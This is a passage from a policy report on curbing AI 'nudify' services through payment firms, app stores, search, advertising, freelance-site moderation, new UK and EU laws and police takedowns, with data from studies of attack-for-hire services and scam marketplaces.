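On some sites, customers who pay by card are sent to an intermediary company, which takes the payment and passes it to the seller as cryptocurrency. The customer sees a familiar checkout page and needn't know anything about cryptocurrency. The customer's bank may see only a payment to the intermediary. Lakatos and a colleague found that some sites used Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram to accept card payments, either directly or through another intermediary.

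Another route uses people's personal accounts. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruits "dealers" through a public form, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Customers send a dealer money through apps such as Venmo, Cash App, Zelle or Revolut, and the dealer forwards it to the site, presumably keeping a share. The payment apps may be able to spot this pattern, because a personal account would receive many small payments from strangers and soon send most of the money on. The site can easily replace dealers if recruits are plentiful, but each dealer risks losing an account they use in everyday life.

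At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars, Telegram's in-app currency, as did most of the Telegram nudify bots the Institute examined. Customers can buy Stars through Apple's and Google's app stores. Both companies prohibit apps that make fake nudes in their stores, but they can't necessarily tell from a purchase of Stars how the customer will spend them. Telegram is better placed to act because it runs the currency and hosts the bots. It could stop a bot from accepting Stars as well as remove it.

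A seller can also use ordinary company paperwork to hide what it sells. One of the busiest sites is registered in England and Belize, and its terms of service specify Estonian law. One company collects the money and another provides the service, so a payment firm that checks only the first may find a legitimate-looking British business and never learn what its customers are buying.

### Whether switching to cryptocurrency means the intervention failed

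If a card company cuts off a nudify site, some customers may give up because they can no longer pay by card. The intervention can still look like a failure if the site switches to cryptocurrency and stays open. It would be more useful to know how many customers give up, but nobody appears to have published a figure for nudify sites.

The closest evidence comes from attack-for-hire services, whose customers pay to flood a website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic. They resemble nudify sites in being cheap, easy to use and popular with people who have little technical skill. Karami, Park and McCoy (2016), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, compared leaked or publicly visible records from three of them:

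| Payment methods | Registered users | Users who paid | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely PayPal | 26,075 | 3,963 | 15% |
| PayPal and Bitcoin | 11,975 | 2,779 | 23% |
| Bitcoin only | 12,935 | 176 | 1.4% |

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of payment methods. The Bitcoin-only service was in the news, so many people may have registered out of curiosity, and its records covered only its first two weeks. Still, 42 of its 225 support requests came from people who wanted to pay by PayPal, so it was evidently losing some sales.

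Karami and colleagues also worked with PayPal and the FBI on an intervention in 2014. They watched 23 attack-for-hire services for about six weeks, then began reporting the services' PayPal accounts, which PayPal investigated and restricted. The average life of an account fell from about eight days to three. The services were unable to accept PayPal payments 63% of the time, up from 20%, and seven of the 23 shut down. Some of the seven might have closed anyway, because such services often open and close. The researchers also followed them for less than seven weeks after the intervention. But many of the other services kept opening new PayPal accounts even after losing money in the old ones, which they would have had little reason to do if Bitcoin had been an adequate replacement.

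Leaked records from the service in the table that took both PayPal and Bitcoin allow a comparison within one business. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, reports that the service earned over $597,000 in two years. PYMNTS, a payments news site, quotes their finding that monthly revenue peaked at over $42,000 in mid-2015, just before PayPal acted against the service, and had fallen to a little over $20,000 by the last full month. *Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, reports that customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Other factors may have contributed to the fall, but these findings are good evidence that the service lost a large share of its business because it lost PayPal.

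The effect on nudify sites today would probably be smaller. More people own cryptocurrency than in 2014, and a button that lets customers pay by card while the seller receives cryptocurrency removes most of the inconvenience. The effect therefore depends on what the customer has to do to pay. A 15-year-old who has to open an account with a cryptocurrency exchange and prove his age may well give up. If he can still type in a card number, the site keeps him as a customer despite having switched payment companies, so the companies that provide those card buttons are the next place to intervene.

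Lost sales could also prevent abuse by people who start with a free trial. In 2024, eight of the twenty sites that Gibson and colleagues studied offered free nudification, but all eight blurred the result or added a large watermark, so users had to pay for a clear image. The 2026 survey doesn't show whether the free images now on offer are clear. Free images also use the seller's computing power, so a site with fewer paying customers may have to offer fewer of them.

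Traffic to the leading sites that Indicator tracks was still rising slightly in late 2025. But sales could fall even if traffic doesn't, because someone who leaves at the payment page still counts as a visitor. A better study would test each payment option on a fixed list of sites every month and compare the sites that lost card payments with those that kept them. Payment firms could provide the number of attempted and completed purchases, and help find out whether customers moved to a different site. If customers did move, one seller's loss might have prevented very little harm.

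Organised fraud groups would be much harder to deter this way. They may already receive money from victims in cryptocurrency, so they could easily use it to buy a face-swapping package. Payment restrictions on buyers are likely to work best against nudify tools, whose customers include many casual users.

### What card companies and stablecoin issuers can do

In August 2025, a bipartisan group of 47 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to major payment companies, urging them to keep their services from supporting the trade in non-consensual deepfakes. The letter was a request, but attorneys general can investigate companies and sue them. The Institute's survey the following March still found the names of large payment companies on nudify sites. The survey can't show whether the letter worked, because it didn't test the payment options and there was no comparable survey from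 before the letter.

Card companies have the most influence over a business that also has lawful customers. The image-model site that banned models of real people in spring 2025 did so partly because of pressure from payment companies, and it could give up those models and keep most of its business. A nudify site's business is making fake nudes, so the realistic aim there is to cut off payment altogether.

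New regulations also contributed to that ban, so it doesn't show what payment pressure would have achieved alone. The ban couldn't remove the models that people already had.

Companies can also block some cryptocurrency payments. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency, usually issued by a company, whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Issuers of the main dollar stablecoins can freeze coins at a particular address so the holder can't spend them. Nobody can do this with Bitcoin, which has no issuer. In November 2023, Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, announced that it had frozen $225 million linked to a human-trafficking and romance-scam syndicate in Southeast Asia. That is little more than 1% of Chainalysis's estimate for all crypto scams in 2025.

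USDT also matters to nudify sites, one of which uses it to pay its affiliates every week. An investigator who identified the address that funds these commissions could report it to the issuer, which could freeze it. That would deprive the seller of money and might frighten off the affiliates, who bring in customers. The seller could switch to another coin, but affiliates might be less willing to accept one whose value can drop before they spend it.

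Speed is the main difficulty, because a freeze affects only the coins still at the address, and a careful seller will move them within hours. Several processors used by nudify sites also create a new address for each sale. Looking for the places where many payments come together, such as a processor's main account or a guarantee marketplace, therefore makes more sense than chasing single purchases. A mistaken freeze can seriously harm an innocent trader who received the coins, so issuers need a quick way to hear objections.

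Existing law may not require any of this. The Institute suggests that Britain's Online Safety Act might allow action against third parties that help a regulated service make money, but it considers this uncertain, particularly for cryptocurrency companies.

### The danger to lawful adult work

Critics object that payment firms already have too much power over lawful sexual expression. A bank or card company gains little from a small adult business and risks fines or bad publicity, so it has a reason to ban the whole category. The people it cuts off may get no explanation and have no comparable company to turn to. In July 2025, the games site itch.io hid all its adult games from its search and browsing pages, saying its payment companies were scrutinizing it. A campaign group had complained about games depicting sexual violence, but itch.io hid many other games too.

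Nudify sites may be easier to identify than this history suggests. Gibson and colleagues accept that sexual expression deserves protection and propose acting only against abusive sites. They would identify these by phrases such as "AI undressing", adverts that suggest abuse, and evidence of how people use the site. A site that invites customers to undress "your girlfriend" is plainly different from one where adults sell pictures of themselves.

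This is persuasive for the sites that now advertise openly, but a payment firm could not rely on keywords for long. Sellers could remove them, just as drug sellers changed their category codes, and a support group for victims might use the same words and lose its donations. A person should check the site before the firm acts, and make a test purchase if the advertising is ambiguous. Many customers of general photo editors and face-swapping apps use them lawfully, so giving the owners a deadline for adding a filter would be more proportionate than cutting off payment.

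Another reply is that payment firms could require proof of consent and leave lawful adult sellers in business. Gibson and colleagues point to checks that parts of the adult industry already use, including collecting performers' identity documents, having people review uploads, and repeatedly comparing a verified person's face with the content. A service that adopted them could still serve a performer who wanted synthetic images of herself.

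These checks create risks for the people they are meant to protect, because the company would have to store identity documents alongside sexual images, and a leak could expose performers to stalking or blackmail. The checks would also be more expensive for small businesses than for large ones. The objection is therefore a strong argument against banning adult content as a category, but a weak one against closing the account of a site that sells fake nudes of women without their consent. Payment firms could limit mistakes by giving a reason for each closure and having a different person review any appeal. They could also publish how many closures they reverse, which would show whether the campaign against unlawful sellers was hurting lawful ones.

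## Removing the tools from app stores, search results, advertising and freelance sites

App stores, search engines, advertising companies and freelance sites can make sellers harder to find. They can therefore act earlier than payment firms, which can only stop customers who have already found a seller. How much this achieves depends on how people reach sellers now.

### How visitors reach nudify sites

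The Institute for Strategic Dialogue broke down the 161 million visits to the ten busiest nudify sites from December 2025 to February 2026 by how people arrived. A visit counts as direct when someone types the address, uses a bookmark or follows a link that doesn't show where they clicked it, as with many links in private messages.

| Route to the site | Visits | Share of all visits | Share if direct visitors first came by the other routes (calculated) |
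|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% | – |
| Search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% | 53% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% | 34% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | 8% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% | 6% |

The third column shows the largest immediate drop in visits that closing each route could cause. If search engines dropped every link to these sites and nobody found another way in, visits would fall by a quarter. Ending all display advertising would remove 2.7% of visits. Even closing all four routes would leave more than half the visits, because direct visitors already have the address.

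But direct visitors must have got the address from somewhere. Suppose someone finds a site through a search and returns four times using a bookmark. Search accounts for only one of the five visits, but without it there might have been none. The last column assumes that direct visitors first arrived by the other routes in the same proportions as everyone else. On that assumption, search leads to about half of all visits in the long run. Some people hear about a site from a friend, so the true figure is probably between 25% and 53%. After a site is removed from search results, an evaluator should expect a small drop in visits at first and a larger one over the following months, as old customers leave and fewer new ones replace them.

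### Search results

When the Institute searched for nudify apps, Google, Bing and Yahoo all returned links to them on the first page. Many of the top results were articles recommending particular tools, some on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. A visitor who goes from Google to such an article and then to a nudify site is counted as coming from a link on another website, so search engines also contribute to that 16%.

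The Institute put the same question to six AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, but all six refused to list nudify apps. It didn't try to persuade them, but a casual user might not either. If people increasingly ask chatbots what they used to ask search engines, refusals could do more to keep people from finding nudify tools than to stop the tools from working.

A search company could run a fixed set of queries every week and check which first-page results lead to a working tool within two clicks. It would then remove the tool and any article promoting it from its results. A person should check each page before it is removed, so that news reports and support pages stay listed. Removing individual web addresses usually fails because the seller moves to a new one and the articles soon link to it. When this happens, the list of removed addresses grows but the share of first-page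 results that lead to a tool stays the same.

### App stores

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an advocacy group that investigates large technology companies, tested apps from Apple's and Google's stores on AI-generated pictures of women. Its report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, lists 47 apps on Apple's store and 55 on Google's that could undress the women or put them in a bikini or other minimal clothing. Of these, 38 were on both stores. Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31. According to ForkLog, Apple later restored two after their developers fixed the problem.

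In April, Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* examined search in the two companies' app stores. Researchers entered seven terms from new accounts and tested the top ten results for each. About 40% of the apps tested in each store could show a woman nude or scantily clad (18 of 46 on Apple's and 20 of 49 on Google's). In three of the seven Apple searches, the first result was an ad Apple had sold for such an app. Both stores' autocomplete suggestions led to more of them. Apple removed 15 apps this time, and Google removed seven.

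The group also retested some of the January apps. Three no longer produced nudes but still put the woman in a bikini. Another app, new to the April investigation, sent users' pictures to xAI's Grok and returned a topless image, although Grok's own app refused such requests in the same tests. The developer said they hadn't known Grok could do this and had tightened the settings. The app also changed its name. In a case like this, the company hosting the model can block the request for every app that uses it, without waiting for a store to find the apps one by one.

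In March the Institute still found numerous apps by searching for common nudify terms, but by June the same terms returned none. In July, however, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google five, as TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026) reports. Apple replied that it had removed three and was closing their developers' accounts, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026).

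In October, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys could download 135 apps with nudify features, according to Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026) explains that the researchers used broader search terms, including one that someone looking for a video-making app might type. With parental controls on, they still downloaded 24 of the apps on the Apple account and 51 on the Google account, because the stores largely let developers set their own apps' age ratings.

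The June and October results are compatible because the stores had apparently dealt with apps that called themselves nudify tools, while apps with innocent descriptions remained. Some of these were deliberately disguised. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as harmless tools and revealed a deepfake interface only after installation. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026).

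### Why download totals overstate abuse

The apps in the January investigation had 705 million downloads in total, and those in the October one had 5.5 billion. The broader search terms must have brought in some extremely popular photo and video editors, so the increase doesn't mean that abuse grew nearly eightfold in nine months. The totals also count everyone who ever installed one of the apps, including people who only wanted to animate a holiday picture.

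The October apps' revenue is also a poor measure of abuse, because most of it probably came from ordinary use. The apps had earned $3.9 billion over their lifetimes, while the best-known estimate for 85 nudify websites is about $36 million a year. One dress-up app in the January investigation had more than 10 million downloads and had earned little more than $100,000. Its developer said that undressing people was never an intended use, and released an Android version with a stronger filter within days.

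The totals show how many phones have an app that could make a fake nude, which helps a school judge how easily pupils could make one. But to estimate abuse, a store would need to know how many requests for nudity each app receives and how many it fulfils. Only the developer or the company hosting the model can count those.

### How a store could enforce its rules

Store reviewers need to test what an app does because descriptions are unreliable, as Daffalla and colleagues also found when they tested face-swapping apps. A reviewer could upload an AI-generated picture of a clothed adult and ask for a nude, then repeat the test from an ordinary account some weeks after approval, in case the app has changed. The store could give makers of general photo editors time to add a filter, but it should remove a disguised nudify tool and close the developer's account. It should then look for the same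 code or payment details under other names.

Removing an app from the store doesn't remove it from people's phones. In the October investigation, apps that Apple and Google had taken down still worked on the test phones. The stores could at least stop collecting subscription payments for them.

Developers usually get around enforcement by renaming apps or uploading new copies, and a store that only blocks obvious search terms will miss them. The warning sign is that obvious terms return nothing, while a large share of the apps returned for more general terms still fail the undressing test. Outside testers should keep some of their search terms unpublished so that a store can't pass just by blocking the published ones.

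### Advertising and social media

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prohibits ads for nudify apps. In June 2025 it announced new technology to detect such ads and sued a Hong Kong company that had repeatedly advertised one of the apps. 404 Media's *Meta Sues Nudify App That Keeps Advertising on Instagram* reports that the lawsuit aims to stop the company from advertising on Meta's platforms. Meta alleges that the company ran more than 87,000 ads through at least 170 business accounts and 135 Facebook pages, according to Particle.news' *Meta Sues Joy Timeline HK for Running 87,000 ‘Nudify’ App Ads*. The company allegedly got past Meta's review by changing web addresses and using harmless pictures.

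The Institute found that advertisers posted the same nudify ad over 600 times for British users between April and July 2025. Meta made its announcement in the middle of that period, so the number can't show whether the new technology helped. But Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* reports that thousands more ads ran afterwards, and its *Explicit ads for nudifiers and AI girlfriend apps continue to plague Meta* reported over 1,000 more later the same month.

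Two counts for 2026 are larger. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* found more than 7,600 ads in the European Union for apps that its researchers confirmed could undress women. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 ads for nudifier websites since February. The two counts probably overlap very little, so the total is likely well above either. Because each count used a different search, we can't tell from them whether the number of ads is rising or falling.

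Indicator had already reported to Meta the web addresses or publishers promoted in 5,909 of the ads in its sample, or 52%. Meta could have caught those ads without better image recognition by comparing new ads with a list of known offenders.

Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the ads in this sample, but that percentage counts an ad removed on the last day of a week-long campaign as a success. The number of people who saw each ad before its removal would be a better measure. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reports that Meta took days to remove even ads containing AI-generated sexual images of children. Many of these ads promoted nudify apps.

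All the ads in the Tech Transparency Project's count came through one advertising agency. Nearly all Chinese advertisers buy space from Meta through eleven such agencies, which makes the agencies a possible chokepoint. At least two dozen of this agency's Facebook pages kept advertising after Meta removed some of their ads. An agency's contract with Meta is harder to replace than a page with no followers. After the investigation, the agency said it had stopped accepting new advertising accounts for nudify, face-swap and AI girlfriend services. Meta told Bloomberg that it takes aggressive steps against nudify apps and can fine advertisers who break its rules. Fining an agency for repeated violations would be fairer to its lawful clients than cutting it off.

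An advertising company could enforce its ban by opening the advertised site or app before each ad runs. If the site or app breaks the rules, the company could block it along with the advertiser and the payer. The company would also need to check whether new accounts use the same payer, pictures or wording. If previously reported sellers still account for a large share of the ads that outsiders find, these checks aren't working.

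Unpaid posts on social media bring in slightly more visitors than display ads do. YouTube sent the most, with 1.8 million visits to the ten busiest sites in three months, followed by X. In the Institute's sample of posts on X, 82% of the 5,745 links to commercial nudify sites led to two sites. Blocking those two addresses would have disabled most of the links, and would be much faster than acting against individual accounts, since 3,674 accounts had promoted a single tool. The sites could switch to new addresses or use links that redirect, so the platform would have to check where each link ends up.

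### Deepfakes made to order on Fiverr

Dawoud and colleagues found 593 listings for sexually explicit AI content on Fiverr, a freelance site that has 3.5 million active buyers and bans both sexual content and deepfakes. They used 21 search phrases, Fiverr's public site indexes and links between related listings to find 810 candidates. A language model then classified 593 of these as sexual based on their text. For comparison, they collected 1,028 listings from three ordinary AI categories and logo design, and 32 (3.1%) were sexual. Buyers are therefore unlikely to come across these services by accident but can easily find them by searching.

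Among the 593 listings, 82.8% offered a service that could produce a deepfake, such as a face swap or work from a reference photograph, and 20.7% offered to train a custom model. Only 1.4% required a photograph of a real person. More than half (54.2%) mentioned OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with adult performers, and many sellers offered to create a fictional woman for such an account. An account like this may deceive subscribers without using anyone's likeness. The researchers placed no orders, so the 82.8% measures what sellers advertise, not how often they make sexual images of someone who hasn't agreed.

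The paper also reports that 87.6% of the listings violated Fiverr's policies. But that figure comes from a language model instructed to judge whether a listing would probably break Instagram's or TikTok's rules, not Fiverr's. Fiverr bans sexual content, so nearly all 593 listings presumably broke its rules.

About three quarters of these sellers had joined in 2025, compared with 28% in the ordinary AI categories. Dawoud and colleagues suggest that some may have come from the big sexual deepfake forum that closed that May. Alternatively, Fiverr may have kept removing older sellers, which would also leave mostly new ones. Data from a single month can't distinguish between these explanations.

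Among sellers with at least one sale, the top tenth took 60.7% of estimated revenue, while the median seller earned an estimated $60. Fiverr could therefore remove most of the business by acting against a few dozen people, if it could keep them from returning.

### Screening freelance listings

Keyword filters worked badly in the researchers' tests. A short list of explicit words found 34% of the sexual listings. A longer list found 58%, but about a third of the listings it flagged were innocent. The language model found 71% and flagged no innocent listings in a sample of 200. Most of the listings it missed had sexual content only in the pictures or behind euphemisms. The 71% is approximate, because the paper describes 57 missed listings, while a sample with 100 sexual listings would produce about 29 at that rate.

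Dawoud and colleagues recommend using language models to screen listings, with stricter review and image checks for the searches where sexual services cluster. They also recommend that Fiverr work with the sites where the images end up. For custom models and reference photographs, they propose either checking consent or banning pictures of identifiable people. In *AI-Generated NSFW Services Are Entering Mainstream Marketplaces*, Dawoud (2026) adds that payment processors should press for compliance.

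The consent check seems the most valuable of these, because it addresses the harm directly and would still be useful on a site that allowed adult work. Automatic screening needs more caution than the perfect result suggests. A test on about 100 ordinary listings can't rule out a 3% error rate, which would mean 3,000 mistaken flags per 100,000. A person should therefore decide whether to remove a listing, since someone's living may depend on it.

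Fiverr also has evidence that outside researchers lack, including the messages between buyer and seller and the finished files. It could examine these when a listing looks suspicious and, after banning a seller, check whether the same payment details appear on a new account. Sellers can respond by using coded wording and offering the sexual version only in private messages, as some already do. If openly sexual listings decline but reviewers find more sexual orders behind ordinary avatar and photo-editing listings, sellers are still offering the same service under different wording.

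## Banning tools, prosecuting sellers and closing marketplaces

Freelance sites can ban sellers, but only governments can fine or imprison them. In 2026 Britain and the European Union made it illegal to supply tools for making fake intimate images. Police have also closed groups of criminal sites and marketplaces, often with large effects in the first week. How much harm a closure prevents depends on how much of the trade moves to other sellers, places or methods, which is called displacement.

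### What the new laws ban

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes supplying such a tool a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a similar ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Companies that break the EU ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

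| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Banned act | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool for creating fake intimate images | Marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent |
| Who is liable | Makers and suppliers, and company officers who consented to the offence or knowingly allowed it | Providers of the system, and deployers who use it for this purpose |
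| General-purpose tools | Covered only if a reasonable person would consider them made or supplied for this use | Covered if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate |
| In force since | 29 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

British prosecutors don't have to prove that the person in a picture objected. Consent matters only to the defence, for which the supplier must prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent images of people who hadn't agreed. A nudify site that accepts any photograph would struggle to do so. The offence covers services and electronic information as well as programs, so it could apply to someone who retrains an open-weight model to make nudes or sells a LoRA for that purpose. British people and companies can also commit the offence abroad.

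A company that stores a tool for a user is exempt if it didn't know what the tool was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A regulator's warning is therefore useful even without a prosecution, because a host that ignores it loses the exemption. The Act also protects people who handle such tools to prevent or investigate crime, and people who assist Ofcom, the communications regulator. Independent researchers who build a nudify model to test filters have no specific exemption and would presumably have to rely on the crime-prevention defence.

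Refusals are legally relevant under the EU's treatment of general-purpose tools. The EU's examples of possible safeguards include training a model to refuse, cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and monitoring for abuse. These safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system, account for foreseeable workarounds and reflect the state of the art. A company that hosts an image editor could break the law just by leaving it as unprotected as Grok was in January.

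Open-weight models are harder to classify. The ban applies to a developer whose model can produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification". If someone has to retrain the model extensively to produce them, the original developer is probably not liable, but anyone who offers the altered version as a nudify service is liable. Courts will have to decide whether adding a ready-made LoRA, which takes a user a few minutes, counts as a significant modification.

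The EU ban leaves out some common abuse. It covers only images that expose intimate parts or show sexual activity, so it doesn't cover ordinary bikini pictures, like many of those Grok made. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore doesn't break this ban, though national criminal law may apply. Britain has separate offences for creating a fake intimate image of an adult and for requesting one (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

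Nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still reachable in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be down. The European Commission had already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools. The ban can't have achieved much within a few hours, but the same analysis provides a baseline of over 38 million visits to the leading sites in October, including more than six million from the EU.

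If all EU visits stopped, worldwide visits would fall by only about 16%, so an evaluator should track EU visits separately. Britain also has a baseline, because the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 163 of the 181 sites on its list appeared to be accessible from the UK on 1 April, three months before the offence came into force. Anyone with the list could repeat that check in a day.

### American state laws and the San Francisco lawsuit

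American states have relied more on civil lawsuits, as in the Arkansas law on image generators. California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, lets victims and public prosecutors sue businesses that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service, including suppliers that keep serving it after receiving evidence of what it does. Prosecutors can therefore put pressure on the hosting and payment companies that sellers depend on, even when the seller is anonymous or abroad.

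San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites in August 2024. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, according to the city attorney's office, ten of them had gone offline or blocked users in California. One operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop.

Ten out of 16 is a respectable result for a city government facing mostly foreign and anonymous defendants. But the ten include both sites that closed and sites that only blocked Californians, who could get back in with a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. The count also doesn't show whether visitors gave up or moved to one of the many sites that the lawsuit didn't name.

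### How to measure a closure

An evaluator needs five measurements:

- **Baseline:** the amount of trade before the closure, averaged over several months, at the targeted sellers and at their competitors.
- **Comparison group:** a similar market that the closure didn't affect, which shows what would probably have happened anyway.
- **Fall:** the difference between expected and actual trade across the whole market.
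- **Time to recovery:** how long the market takes to return to its expected level.
- **Displacement:** the share of the targeted sellers' lost trade that reappears elsewhere.

In this invented example, a country closes five nudify sites after heavy press coverage. In a neighbouring country that takes no action, visits to nudify sites fall by 10% in the following month and by 20% after six months, as interest fades. The evaluator assumes that visits in the first country would have fallen by the same percentages without the closures.

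| Monthly visits | Before | Month 1, expected | Month 1, actual | Month 6, expected | Month 6, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed sites, old addresses | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 0 | 800,000 | 0 |
| Same sellers, new addresses | 0 | 0 | 150,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| Other nudify sites | 500,000 | 450,000 | 750,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| **Total** | **1,500,000** | **1,350,000** | **900,000** | **1,200,000** | **1,100,000** |

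In the first month, the closed sites lose the 900,000 visits they would otherwise have had. Of these, 150,000 reappear at the sellers' new addresses and 300,000 at other sites, so displacement is 50% and the market is 33% smaller than expected. In the sixth month, 700,000 of the 800,000 lost visits reappear, so displacement is 88% and the market is 8% smaller than expected.

A regulator that counted only visits to the old addresses would report a 100% reduction in both months. One that compared total visits with the level before the closure would report a 27% fall in month six, although most of that fall would have happened without the closure.

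The closure still reduced visits over the half-year. If the monthly fall shrank steadily between the first and sixth months, the country had about 1.65 million fewer visits than expected, a reduction of 22%. An evaluator who looked only at month six would miss most of this benefit.

The fall in the number of victims could be much smaller than 22% if the people who stop visiting are mainly the curious.

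### The attack-for-hire takedowns of 2022 and 2023

The best-studied closures are of attack-for-hire services, which sell denial-of-service attacks. PayPal had earlier tried to cut these services off. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two waves of takedowns by American, British and Dutch police. Some of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation, so they weren't entirely independent, but this gave them unusually good data, including a record of visits to the seized web addresses.

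On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 services and took about half of all such services offline. Police in the United States and Britain arrested seven people. Twenty-five of the 48 services came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually at an address very like the old one. The new addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had.

The researchers also counted attacks, using four sources: two networks of decoy computers that attackers try to exploit, a company that protects clients from attacks, and the services' own published totals.

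| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall | Fall allowing for season and trend (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy network 1 | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| Decoy network 2 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Protection company, attacks typical of these services | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Services' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The adjusted figures come from the researchers' statistical models and are less precise than they look. For the first decoy network, the data are compatible with a fall of between 3% and 62%. Attacks also often decline at Christmas, which complicates the comparison. Two of the four sources showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there had been no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured fall as an upper limit on what the police achieved.

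The reduction in attacks lasted about six weeks at most. If the adjusted figures are accurate, a reduction of that size and length would prevent 1.5% to 5% of a year's attacks.

The second wave, on 5 May 2023, had less effect. Police seized 13 addresses belonging to 11 services, nine of which they had also targeted in December. All 11 came back, half of them within 42 hours, and none of the four sources showed a statistically significant fall in attacks. The operators seem to have been better prepared, since the nine repeat targets typically had a working site an hour after registering a new address, compared with eight hours for services in the first wave.

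The first wave had probably driven out the less committed sellers, so the second mostly hit those who were determined to stay. A regulator that closes nudify sites should likewise expect later rounds of seizures to achieve less than the first.

After the operation, visits to the seized and reopened sites stayed far below their old level, but attacks recovered within weeks. The two largest services, which accounted for over half of self-reported attacks, had survived both waves, and new small services had appeared. Measuring only the seized sites would therefore have made the operation look like a lasting success.

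An earlier operation had much the same result. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that attack traffic fell only temporarily after the FBI took down 15 sites in December 2018.

Vu and colleagues also found that some services supplied attacks wholesale, taking orders automatically from other sites. Ten suppliers received 97% of the automated requests that reached the seized addresses. Some nudify businesses also sell wholesale, so shutting down one supplier could disable many sites that look like separate businesses.

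Warning customers may have a longer-lasting effect than seizures, and it costs very little. In late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency began buying search ads that told people looking for these services that attacks were illegal. The ads cost a few thousand pounds and coincided with six months in which attacks on British targets stopped growing while those elsewhere kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the ads stopped, and similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results. Nudify sites also get many customers through search engines, so police could test the same approach by running ads in some regions and not others.

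### How the guarantee marketplaces moved

Organised fraud groups buy many of their supplies from guarantee marketplaces, which operate mainly through Chinese-language Telegram groups. The operator holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers, and sellers also pay a deposit that can be used to compensate buyers if a deal goes wrong. Fraudsters can therefore buy from strangers without much risk.

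The largest of these marketplaces was Huione Guarantee, which opened in 2021 and belonged to a Cambodian conglomerate. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, by Tom Robinson of the blockchain-analysis company Elliptic, puts its total transactions at at least $31 billion. In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to designate the parent company a money-laundering concern. Telegram then deleted thousands of the marketplace's channels, and Huione announced it was closing.

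Huione had already bought 30% of a competitor, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024, and it now encouraged its merchants to move there. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops*, Elliptic, which was tracking dozens of marketplaces, saw the merchants move rapidly to Tudou and others.

Tudou declined after Cambodian and Chinese authorities arrested Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Prince Group, on 6 January 2026 and sent him to China. British and American authorities had accused the Prince Group of running scam compounds with forced labour, which it denies. In the few days after the arrest, activity in Tudou's main cryptocurrency wallets dropped suddenly and its public groups effectively stopped trading. By then Tudou had handled more than $12 billion. In April, China also obtained the extradition of the chairman of Huione's parent company, which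 Chinese authorities describe as a Prince Group subsidiary.

Most of the trade that analysts can still see seems to have gone to a third marketplace, Xinbi Guarantee. Telegram had deleted Xinbi's channels in May 2025 too, but Xinbi opened new ones. By mid-2026 it had more than half a million users and was handling $35 million a day. Telegram told researchers that it no longer prohibited guarantee marketplaces because they gave Chinese users a way around their government's limits on moving money abroad.

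The United States acted against Xinbi in September 2026. Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, reports that the Treasury imposed sanctions, a court authorised the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels, and investigators seized $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets. That sum equals about a day and a half of Xinbi's trade. The main channel had disappeared by 9 September. It would be premature to call the operation a success, because reports from that week can't show whether Xinbi reopened elsewhere or where its merchants went.

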